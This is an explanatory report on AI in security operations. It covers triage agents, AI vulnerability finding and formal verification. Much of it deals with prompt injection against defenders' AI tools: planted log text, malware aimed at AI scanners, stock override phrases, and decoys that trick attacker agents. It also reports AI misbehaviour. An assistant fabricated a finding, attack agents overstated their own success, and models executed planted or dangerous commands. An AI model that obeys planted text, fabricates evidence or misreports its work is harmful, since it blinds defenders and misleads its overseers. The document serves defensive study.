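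Analysts kept at least some of the Companion's draft text in 98 of the 108 tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 72. The Companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. On a university network, such an alert usually comes from a student trying something out. Analysts knew this, but the Companion had no tool that could have provided this information.

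### What the time saved could cost

Suppose the insurer's monitoring raises 600 alerts a day and a person needs 10 minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 100 hours a day. The insurer has five analysts who can each spend six hours a day on alerts, so together they read 180. Of the year's 219,000 alerts, 100 come from real intrusions, and each intrusion causes one alert.

If an AI closes 70 per cent of alerts, the analysts have just enough time to handle the remaining 180. If it wrongly closes a fraction *w* of the alerts about real intrusions, the insurer's analysts won't see 100*w* intrusions a year. The table uses the miss rates of AIDA and of the best of the five ordinary designs.

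| Who picks the 180 alerts that people read | Intrusions lost per year |
|---|---|
| Nobody (chosen at random) | 70 |
| AI that wrongly closes 40.4% of real alerts | 40 |
| AI that wrongly closes 3.1% of real alerts | 3 |

A poor triage agent can do better than a team that leaves most of its alerts unread. But a real team would start with the most severe alerts and lose fewer than 70. A company with the 17 analysts needed to read every alert would lose none at this stage, so it would be worse off with the weaker AI, however many hours the AI saved.

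The insurer would struggle to find the AI's miss rate by checking closed alerts. The weaker AI would close about 153,000 alerts a year, and 99.97 per cent of those closures would be correct because real intrusions are so rare. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain no mistakes. The insurer would learn more by staging harmless imitation attacks and counting how many of the resulting alerts the AI closes.

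### Reconstructing what an agent did

The SOC also has to monitor the claims agent, and ordinary logs describe it poorly. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to summarise a configuration file and send the summary to a web address. The plan is explicit in the prompt, but the logs a SIEM normally collects record only the resulting events, such as a network connection.

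The refund log already links the person, the agent and the payment, and the insurer stores the customer's email with it. To reconstruct the agent's steps, an analyst would also need:

- the model's standing instructions, notes from memory and retrieved documents, as they stood at the time;
- the model's name, version and output;
- every tool call, not only the payment, with its inputs, the action gate's decision and the result;
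- the same records from any other agent that took part, under the same reference number.

The insurer has to keep the original output because the same model may produce a different answer if an investigator runs it again. The agent's explanation can't replace it, because that is also text generated by the model. In one university ticket, the Companion listed a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked like every other finding, and an analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where it had come from.

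Evidence is easier to trust when something other than the model records it. Analysts gave the Companion only three tickets in its first four weeks. The researchers then used ordinary software to take a screenshot of each page the agent consulted, and analysts kept at least some of those screenshots in 90 per cent of the next 105 tickets. AIDA also uses a program without a language model to run searches and record the results in a log, where nobody can overwrite an entry. The log distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed, while a model's summary might confuse the two.

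These logs have to last as long as the agent's memory. An insurer that deletes prompts after 30 days couldn't trace a bad decision to a false note planted in that memory months before. The SOC also can't simply give all the logs to a language model, because even models that accept a million tokens get worse at following such records as the records get longer.

### Acting without waiting for a person

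By 2:40 that Sunday morning, the SOC's agent has concluded that a thief is using Priya's account. It could lock the account immediately or wait for approval from an analyst who is asleep. The Binance theft took about four minutes, so approval can easily come too late. But a mistaken action also causes harm, from inconveniencing one clerk if the agent locks the wrong account to stopping every customer's claim if it disconnects the payment system.

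Let *p* be the chance that the agent is right, *L* the loss that the insurer avoids by acting now rather than after approval, and *C* the cost of acting wrongly. On average, acting at once is better if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is £20,000. If locking Priya's account by mistake costs £200, the agent should act when it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. If disconnecting the payment system by mistake costs £100,000, it should act only when that chance is above 83 per cent. An agent whose alerts are right 80 per cent of the time could therefore lock the account but should ask before disconnecting the payment system.

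A single policy for every action would get one of these cases wrong. One of GAO's options for policymakers is to require human authorisation of "consequential" AI-initiated actions, and Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review of high-impact decisions. Neither rules out automatic action when little is at stake. The insurer could automate more actions by making them easy to undo, for example with a lock that expires after an hour unless an analyst confirms it.

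Even without an approval step, the investigation takes time. An agent that needs 28 minutes to reach a verdict would also have been too slow for the last four minutes of the Binance attack. Only a simple control, such as a fixed limit on withdrawals, could have acted in that time. The agent would have been fast enough during the nine days between the misuse of Binance's AI tool and the theft.

### Over-reliance and lost skills

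Human approval adds little if the reviewer always agrees with the AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews and other qualitative work with 25 SOC practitioners, identifies over-reliance as a central concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of over-reliance from research on older automated systems: people overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice.

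In the phishing trial, Bono deliberately included both false alarms and missed attacks among the agent's verdicts. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, 54 per cent of analysts who saw the verdict made the same mistake, against 48 per cent of those working without the agent, a difference that could be due to chance. When it called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed it 46 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for those without the agent. Analysts stayed alert when the agent flagged an email but relaxed when it called one harmless, and a mistake of the second kind lets an attacker carry on.

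When the agent wrongly judged malicious emails harmless, analysts who saw its verdict still caught 54 per cent of them, and analysts who worked without the agent caught 83 per cent. If the agent closes such emails automatically, nobody catches any. Bono concludes that little is gained by having people read emails the agent has judged harmless, since they mostly agree with it, but this understates the value of their review. The insurer could have analysts check a small share of closed alerts with the verdict hidden, mixed with some staged attacks, and still keep most of the time saved.

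In the university SOC, the Companion labelled 38 tickets harmless, and analysts closed all of them as harmless. The Companion may have been right every time, or the analysts may have stopped looking closely. The records don't show which, because nobody investigated those tickets independently.

A trial with 25 emails or two alerts also can't show whether analysts lose their skills over several years. The worry is reasonable, since junior analysts learn by doing the routine work that agents now take over. The university's SOC trains students, and its managers gave the Companion only to students with at least six months' experience. By the end, one of these students said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

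GAO suggests maintaining the workforce's existing skills and keeping rule-based tools or manual procedures ready in case the AI fails. If it did fail, the insurer's five analysts would again face 600 alerts a day, and they could read 180 of them only if they were still in practice. Regular shifts without the AI would keep them in practice and let the insurer measure how long an alert now takes by hand.

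## AI in finding and repairing software flaws

The SOC can remove an intruder from the insurer's network, but the intruder can return through the same software flaw until somebody repairs it. Language models now find such flaws faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that six months of scanning open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use. People had reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing else.

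### From a suspected flaw to an installed update

Suppose the insurer's website uses an open-source library to read the photographs that customers upload, and the library mishandles one unusual kind of image. Getting rid of the flaw takes seven steps:

1. **Find it.** A person or a tool notices code that looks wrong.
2. **Confirm it.** Somebody reproduces the fault and checks that nobody has already reported it.
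3. **Judge its severity.** A flaw that lets a stranger run code on the insurer's server matters more than one that spoils a thumbnail.
4. **Write a patch.** This is the change to the code that removes the flaw.
5. **Test the patch.** It has to stop the fault without breaking ordinary photographs.
6. **Release it.** The library's maintainers, who are often volunteers, review the patch and publish a new version.
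7. **Install it.** The insurer has to notice the new version, try it with its own website and put it into use.

Models have sped up the search for flaws more than any other stage, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, each reading a different part of a program. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) identified verification, triage and patching as the remaining bottleneck. Models can also help with these steps by drafting patches, running tests and building exploits, which are working attacks that prove a flaw is real. But maintainers still decide whether a report matters and whether a patch suits the rest of their project, and the organisations that run the software still decide when they can safely update it.

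### DARPA's planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so nobody can measure what share of them a tool has found. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) by planting flaws in open-source code. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, calls it the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help.

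In the AIxCC final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, but official accounts differ on how many were planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70, which means the systems found 77 per cent and patched 61 per cent. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, gives a total of 63 challenges, which raises those shares to 86 and 68 per cent. DARPA's results page describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but 43 out of 54 would be 80 per cent. On either total, the systems found a much larger share than the 37 per cent found in the 2024 semi-final.

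In DARPA's final, a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task, such as demonstrating or patching a flaw, cost about $152. That is the cost of one team's success, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Computing for the whole final cost $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. This total covers seven teams searching the same code, and also the work of finding 18 real flaws that DARPA hadn't planted, so neither $152 nor $8,300 is the price of an ordinary repair.

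The final, which used planted flaws, also left out the slowest steps: persuading busy maintainers to accept a patch and waiting for users to install it. DARPA afterwards offered the finalists up to $1.4 million for work on real projects, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time that work ended in March 2026.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair important software before attackers obtained similar models. The launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which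 supports open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic extended it to about 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported its first results in May. In one month, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

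Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Far fewer flaws reached the end of the chain:

| Stage, 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| Checkers found them real | 1,587 |
| Checkers also rated them high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers received them as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

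The 530 include some that Anthropic sent without a human check, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw, some had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and many had too much to do.

The first reason has since weakened. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in early June that maintainers had received 1,596 reports of all severities and fixed 97. About 11 weeks later, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, and 247 entries in its public ledger were withdrawn or duplicates. Even if all these patches and entries concerned the June reports, more than half of those reports still had no recorded patch.

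In June, the security writer Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details. Anthropic withholds the details because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial answer, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger and releases the text later, so anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't changed the record since it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw is real.

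### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The Glasswing totals don't show how much of the increase came from a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished the ability to discover flaws from the ability to develop exploits for known ones.

To measure AI progress on exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview jumped about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

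The evidence on discovery was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) had reported in February that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with little prompting. Mozilla's tenfold increase might also reflect greater effort, since Anthropic's update doesn't compare the effort spent on the two versions of Firefox.

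The available benchmarks don't settle the question either. In CyberGym, which Anthropic cites, models receive a description of each flaw and must write code that triggers it, so the benchmark tests whether they can confirm flaws more than whether they can find them. Models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent this year.

Epoch AI also looked at curl, a data-transfer library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was genuine, and its severity was low. This suggests that the earlier tools had left little to find, but curl is unusually well checked, so the result can't be generalised to the thousands of libraries that nobody has examined closely.

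A model's ability to write exploits can still help defenders, because a working attack confirms that a flaw is real and saves a person from having to confirm it. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

### The maintainers' queue

Maintainers used to complain mainly about worthless AI-written reports. Anthropic now describes a change from "mostly slop" to high-quality reports, and the outside firms' checks support this, finding that about nine in ten of the serious Glasswing findings were real. Better reports may not reduce maintainers' work, because a real flaw needs a patch, tests and a release, whereas a maintainer can just close a false report. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

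Anthropic (2026) also uses a looser standard for "real" findings than a maintainer might. It counts a finding as a true positive even if it duplicates a known one or the maintainers decide not to fix it. In November Anthropic lowered its count of the reports it had sent to maintainers, partly because many described the same bugs as others.

Severity ratings have been less dependable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two grades and maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Maintainers had rated only some of the findings, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells help with prioritising vulnerabilities. Even so, when nine in ten findings are rated near the top, a volunteer with little time can't easily tell where to start. Mythos Preview may judge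 severity better than older models, as Epoch AI thought, but still exaggerate it.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is likely to happen more often as findings wait for review. The ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421, and Garrity couldn't explain the difference.

Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had patched, 75 of 530 as of May, so the true average will be longer.

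Repairs go faster when the finder owns the code. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in software they could change without needing permission. Reporting flaws in smaller batches may also help. The AI system FuzzingBrain found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. An insurer that scans the libraries it uses would therefore do more good by sending maintainers a few confirmed flaws, each with a tested patch, than by forwarding every possible flaw a model flags.

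### How a patch can reveal the flaw

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers target everyone else. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source library. If the new version of a photo library checks an image's size before copying it, an attacker can infer that the old version didn't. Attackers can also compare versions of a closed-source program, although this takes more skill.

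Researchers usually hold back the details of a flaw for about 45 days after a patch appears to give users time to update, but the patch itself is already public.

Better models make the delay more dangerous because they need less help to turn a known flaw into an attack. Anthropic tested this on flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had patched in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test started from known flaws, so it didn't measure how well either model could work out a flaw from its patch alone.

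If the insurer installs updates once a month, patches go uninstalled for about 15 days on average, during which attackers can study them. Installing every update immediately is also risky. In February, users who updated Cline's tool during an eight-hour window received a release that Cline had not authorised. The insurer could hold routine updates for a few days but quickly install security fixes for any software strangers can reach, after checking that the maintainers issued them. It could also run the photo library in a sandbox, where an unpatched flaw would expose little beyond the photograph.

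### Proving that flaws are absent

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program handles every input covered by a stated condition, whereas testing shows only that it handled the inputs somebody tried. For example, if a program copies *n* bytes only after checking that *n* is no larger than the space available, a proof can show that the copy is safe for every *n* without anyone trying each value.

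Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project worked. Many libraries already come with a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random data to the library in the hope of making it crash. The project's software did the following for each harness:

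1. It compiled the harness and library into one program, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
2. It combined that program with mathematical models of the processor and operating system, and generated the statement to prove. In essence, this was that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and a separate program called Rocq checked it.
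4. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version.

A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but people rarely need to read it because the Rocq proof assistant rejects invalid steps, whoever wrote them. People do need to check the patches, because a model could make a program impossible to crash by removing its functionality. The project therefore penalised patches and logged them for review. It found hundreds of bugs across 239 harnesses, including some that random testing would probably miss because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

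The proofs cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, which are far less common than the x86 chips in most servers. Leip (2026) published a similar proof for an x86 program later in October in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's company, Zellic, describes x86 as notably harder to model.

A more serious limit is that each proof covers only what its harness does. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which a library opens 64 bytes of data and a customer's program reads 40 bytes, then another 40. The library should stop the second read after the remaining 24 bytes, but it compares each request with the full 64, so the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof correctly shows that the harness never crashes, even though the library is unsafe.

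Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have released them for 29 libraries. These are harder to prove because the proof must cover sequences of any length. Until somebody proves them, the comparison with seL4 is good evidence that proofs now take much less effort to write, but not that the 123 libraries are verified as thoroughly as seL4, whose proof covers what the kernel is supposed to do as well as whether it crashes.

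A proof that a program is correct also depends on the software the program runs on. In April a post on kirancodes described tests of a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents had written and formally verified in the language Lean. The tests exposed a flaw in Lean's runtime.

Some faults never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break unwritten rules about how software should work. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs. Anthropic tested four ways of using LLMs to find them, and the simplest worked best. If a customer clicked twice, the insurer's refund program could pay them twice without causing a memory error. Before Claude could prove that this never happens, someone at the insurer would have to write down that the program may pay each refund only once.

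## Attacks on the AI tools that defenders use

AI tools that rank alerts, investigate intrusions or scan code have to read text that attackers wrote, which makes prompt injection easy. Security tools open malicious documents every day, while an office assistant may go months without opening one. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a visitor can choose much of what a company's logs record, including the web address requested, the browser's user-agent string and any username tried. The request that attacks a server can therefore also contain text meant to hide the attack.

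Security tools also tend to have broad access. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) notes that logs routinely contain passwords, internal network addresses and personal data, and that some tools can also block addresses or disable accounts. Planted text can make such a tool miss an attack, take a harmful action or leak what it has read.

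### An alert that nobody reads

Suppose an intruder who wants the insurer's customer database starts by trying stolen passwords on the staff login page.

1. In some attempts, the intruder enters text meant for a language model in place of a username.
2. The login server records the text exactly as entered, as it should.
3. A detection rule notices the failed logins and raises an alert that includes the text.
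4. The triage assistant reads the alert and, because of the planted text, ranks it as routine.
5. The SOC's analysts have time for 180 of the day's 600 alerts, and this one is not among them.

If one of the passwords works, the intruder is inside and nobody is looking, although the detection rule worked and the log is accurate.

With more access, the assistant could do more damage. If it could disable accounts, the planted text might make it lock out the analysts on duty. If it could contact outside services, the text might make it send them a password found in another log.

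### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Attackers already put such text in malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described an apparent prototype containing instructions for any AI that analysed it. The instructions failed against the models in Check Point's demonstration.

By 2026 attackers were using the technique in real attacks. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reported in September that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that contained a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. The request had no effect when the script ran. ESET concluded that it was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) had described a similar trick in June. These attackers exploit safeguards meant to keep models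 from helping with weapons, so a scanner built on a more cautious model may be easier to stop.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) found 38 fake system messages in Mac spyware that it linked with high confidence to North Korean activity. The messages reported crashes and full disks, apparently to make an AI triage tool treat its own session as failing.

These cases show what the attackers intended, but not that they fooled anyone's AI tool. The evidence on effectiveness comes from tests. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's Talos security team, examined 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs. Talos searches for such text, so the 84 samples don't show how common it is. But at least four other groups or individuals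 had copied one of the messages word for word, which makes sense because adding it takes little effort.

### Planted log entries in the laboratory

The evidence on planted log entries also comes from laboratories. In May, Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as a security analyst. They wrote artificial logs and planted four kinds of text in 120 malicious entries. The table shows how often the most effective kind succeeded.

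| Defence | Attack labelled harmless | Attack missing or played down in summary | No action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus removal of suspicious words | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. In the tests behind the 96 per cent figure, it never explicitly labelled an attack harmless, so a monitor that checked only for wrong labels would have missed every failure. Limiting the model to fixed answers improved summaries but made labelling worse than it was with marking alone, so a SOC should test each defence on every task it gives the tool.

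The best-known attack, a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, never changed a label. A simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang built from older research had predicted that this attack would succeed 92 per cent of the time against an undefended model. A supplier that tested its product only with direct orders would learn very little. The experiment is limited because it used one model and the attackers could not revise their text after seeing the results.

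*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether planted logs could trigger harmful actions. In April, Shah asked eight models to troubleshoot cloud systems and planted 32 malicious entries in the material they read. The test software intercepted every command before it ran. When the models had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Sonnet identified the planted text as an attack in 72 per cent of runs, but in 19 per cent it issued another command that Shah classed as dangerous. Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of runs on harmless logs, so the planted text did not cause all of its failures.

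Shah also found weaknesses in commercial filters that a company might use to protect a security assistant. Microsoft's flagged one of the 32 entries and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same text outside a log. Logs are full of commands and error messages, so a planted command doesn't stand out. Amazon's filter didn't inspect the results of an agent's tools. Shah's results suggest that filters can miss text aimed at an AI analyst even when it is readable, whereas Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be readable.

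### Separating reading from acting

The simplest protection against harmful actions is to give the model that reads logs no tools to act with. In Shah's test, telling the models to report problems without fixing them cut word-for-word obedience to attackers' instructions to below 2 per cent for seven of the eight, but Llama still obeyed 30 per cent of the time. Without tools, it could not have carried out any of the instructions.

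Ordinary software can control a SOC's automatic responses. Koutidis and colleagues let their model choose only from a closed list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling an account. The software writes the command, checks the format of the details and can wait for human approval. In a trial with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one, it proposed stopping a program but named an invalid target, which the format check would have rejected. In the other four, it proposed blocking an address when the right response was to disable a stolen account. None of these actions was carried out, because the system was set to require approval for all of them.

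A supplier's address would pass a format check just as an attacker's would, so planted text could still make the model cut off a supplier. The insurer could add a list of addresses and accounts that the software never blocks without approval.

Defenders also need to limit how often an AI assistant acts. Letting it lock an account on weak evidence is reasonable if a mistaken lock costs £200 and mistakes are occasional. But an attacker who can trigger the mistake at will could lock out every clerk at once. Koutidis and colleagues built a system that limits how many actions it takes in each cycle and how soon it can repeat one against the same target.

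### Rules that planted text can't persuade

A model without tools can still miss attacks. Pandey and Bhujang's model had no tools, and all its failures were bad labels, summaries or advice. The insurer therefore needs some detection that doesn't depend on the model. It could send alerts from its most serious rules straight to an analyst, and let the assistant raise their priority but never lower it. If those rules produced 30 alerts a day, they would fill a sixth of the 180 places in the analysts' queue.

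Software can also clean the logs before the model reads them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which false system records led AI agents to compromise the computers they managed. Cleaning the records according to their structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal work. The insurer could similarly replace each attempted username with a neutral label, since the assistant rarely needs the exact text.

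Koutidis and colleagues also tested filters. Their 14-billion-parameter model recognised 25 per cent of 200 malicious log entries by itself. With an LLM filter around it, the system caught 94.5 per cent and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. The typical delay rose from 0.31 to 14 seconds, which would add about two hours and twenty minutes of processing for 600 alerts a day. A 14-second delay is acceptable for triage but too long for deciding whether to let someone log in.

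The 94.5 per cent figure is weak evidence about text meant to hide an intrusion, however, because the malicious entries came mostly from public collections of harmful requests. A set of fixed rules caught all 50 entries with disguised text and raised no false alarms, but the researchers had written the rules to undo exactly those disguises.

### When the security AI fails

GAO defines a fallback as an alternative, arranged in advance, for when an AI system becomes unavailable, fails or gives results inconsistent with its purpose. A scanner's refusal to read a file is easy to notice, and the insurer should then hold the file for another tool or a person. Treating "no result" as "no threat" would let the file through, as UAC-0099 intended.

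Wrong results are harder to notice, because the assistant appears to be working. The staged attacks that measure the assistant's miss rate can also help catch wrong results, if some of them contain planted text. If the assistant ranked a staged alert too low, the SOC could go back to ranking alerts by the severity the detection rules assign. It would lose the assistant's judgement, but an intruder couldn't use planted text to lower an alert's ranking. Neither Shah nor Koutidis and colleagues tested a fallback, so their results don't show how well a SOC would cope with one.

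Recovery also depends on logs that neither the assistant nor an intruder can quietly change. The assistant can have permission to read the log but not to edit or delete entries. The logging software can also link the entries in a hash chain, as Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, did in a test laboratory. Each new entry *r*ₙ gets a fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

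*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

Here *H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes. Changing an old entry makes its fingerprint and every later one wrong. Ghifiardi acknowledges that someone who can replace the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, so the insurer should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system.

### Decoys for attackers' AI agents

Attackers' AI agents also have to read text that their opponents control. Defenders have long used honeypots, which are fake systems that exist only to attract intruders. In late 2024, researchers began planting instructions in them to make AI attackers reveal themselves or disrupt their own work. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues note in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Some designs also took over the attacker's computer. Pasquini and colleagues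 regard this as a form of hacking back and therefore not generally usable. The computer may also belong to another of the attacker's victims.

Newer decoys use believable fakes instead of hidden instructions. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot that adapts its replies to what the agent has already done. Roh, Ryu and colleagues tested a different design in November (*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, 2026). They tested it against attackers including ARTEX, a set of attack agents that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July.

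| Study | Attacker | Successful attacks without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentTrap* | Eight agents | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, same tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi | Small open model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20, with the flaw also fixed |

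In Roh and colleagues' design, a language model reads a web application's code and plans fake pages and passwords, which typically costs just over $2. Fixed software then watches each visitor. Anyone who uses a fake password, opens a fake page or attacks a predicted weak spot goes to an isolated copy of the application from then on. The software typically identified ARTEX within 30 seconds. ARTEX's attacks still worked on the copy in 26 of the 60 tasks, so the defence often diverted a successful attack instead of preventing it. AgentTrap left the real weakness within reach, which may explain its smaller effect.

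The zeros are less reliable than they look. Nine of ARTEX's first 40 tasks with decoys had no valid run, mostly because the agent had used a forbidden web tool. The test also gave the software an easy way to recognise each visitor, whereas a real attacker could change address and appear to be a new visitor. The only innocent visitor was a simple program that followed links. If the software mistook a real customer for an attacker, the customer would stay on the copy, and any claim they filed there would never reach the insurer.

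Roh and colleagues also didn't compare their decoys with simply blocking the same visitors. Ghifiardi made a related comparison with a small mock service that leaked a real access key. Fixing the leak stopped all 20 attacks without any decoys, so adding a decoy key couldn't prevent any more. The decoy key did identify the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, which let the software cut off their access. In two earlier sessions, before the leak was fixed, another model took the real key and ignored the decoys beside it. These were small models attacking one simple service, but the results suggest that a company should first fix the flaws it knows about. Decoys like those of Roh and colleagues may help more with flaws that nobody has found yet.

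Decoys work as alarms because honest users have no reason to touch them. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, though, a legitimate AI agent that already had a valid key used the decoy key and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the tests.

Attackers can also teach their agents to suspect decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that identified 97 per cent of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed the signs, compared with 19 per cent without the list. But suspicion doesn't always protect an agent. ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those reports it correctly dismissed something else as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

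Decoys can also reveal which model an attacker is using. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services that require visitors to name their model and write short texts, such as a note explaining a change, before they receive anything that looks valuable. On two of these services, the answers identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of cases. Most of this accuracy came from agents truthfully naming their model. Writing style alone identified the right model in 36 to 54 per cent of cases, which is the more relevant range if the attacker tells the agent to lie. A SOC could use these identifications to look for links between intrusions, but thousands of people may use the same model, so a match doesn't identify the attacker.

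## How AI changes the speed and scale of attack and defence

Criminals and spies also attack real networks with ARTEX, the attack agents that decoys diverted in the laboratory. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) linked ARTEX to a reported break-in at the European Commission in October. The article covered a November blog post in which the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers attack faster, more often and more efficiently, without changing their goals much.

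AI could make each attack faster, let one person run more attacks at once, reduce the skill an attacker needs, or supply new techniques. A faster attack leaves the insurer's SOC less time to respond, while more attacks make it more likely that somebody tries the one old password the insurer forgot to cancel.

### Less time per attack

In May 2026 the security company Sophos found a malware laboratory running inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen AI agents that wrote malicious code, tested it against commercial security products and improved it after each test. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and Sophos estimated that they did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks. The person running them later deployed ransomware and stole data. GAO lists what appears to be the same case under June.

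In their notes, the agents reported almost complete success at avoiding detection, but Sophos' analysts found that the evidence didn't fully support this. The time saved was in preparation. The case doesn't show that the attacker moved any faster once inside the network, which is the only stage at which a victim's SOC can respond.

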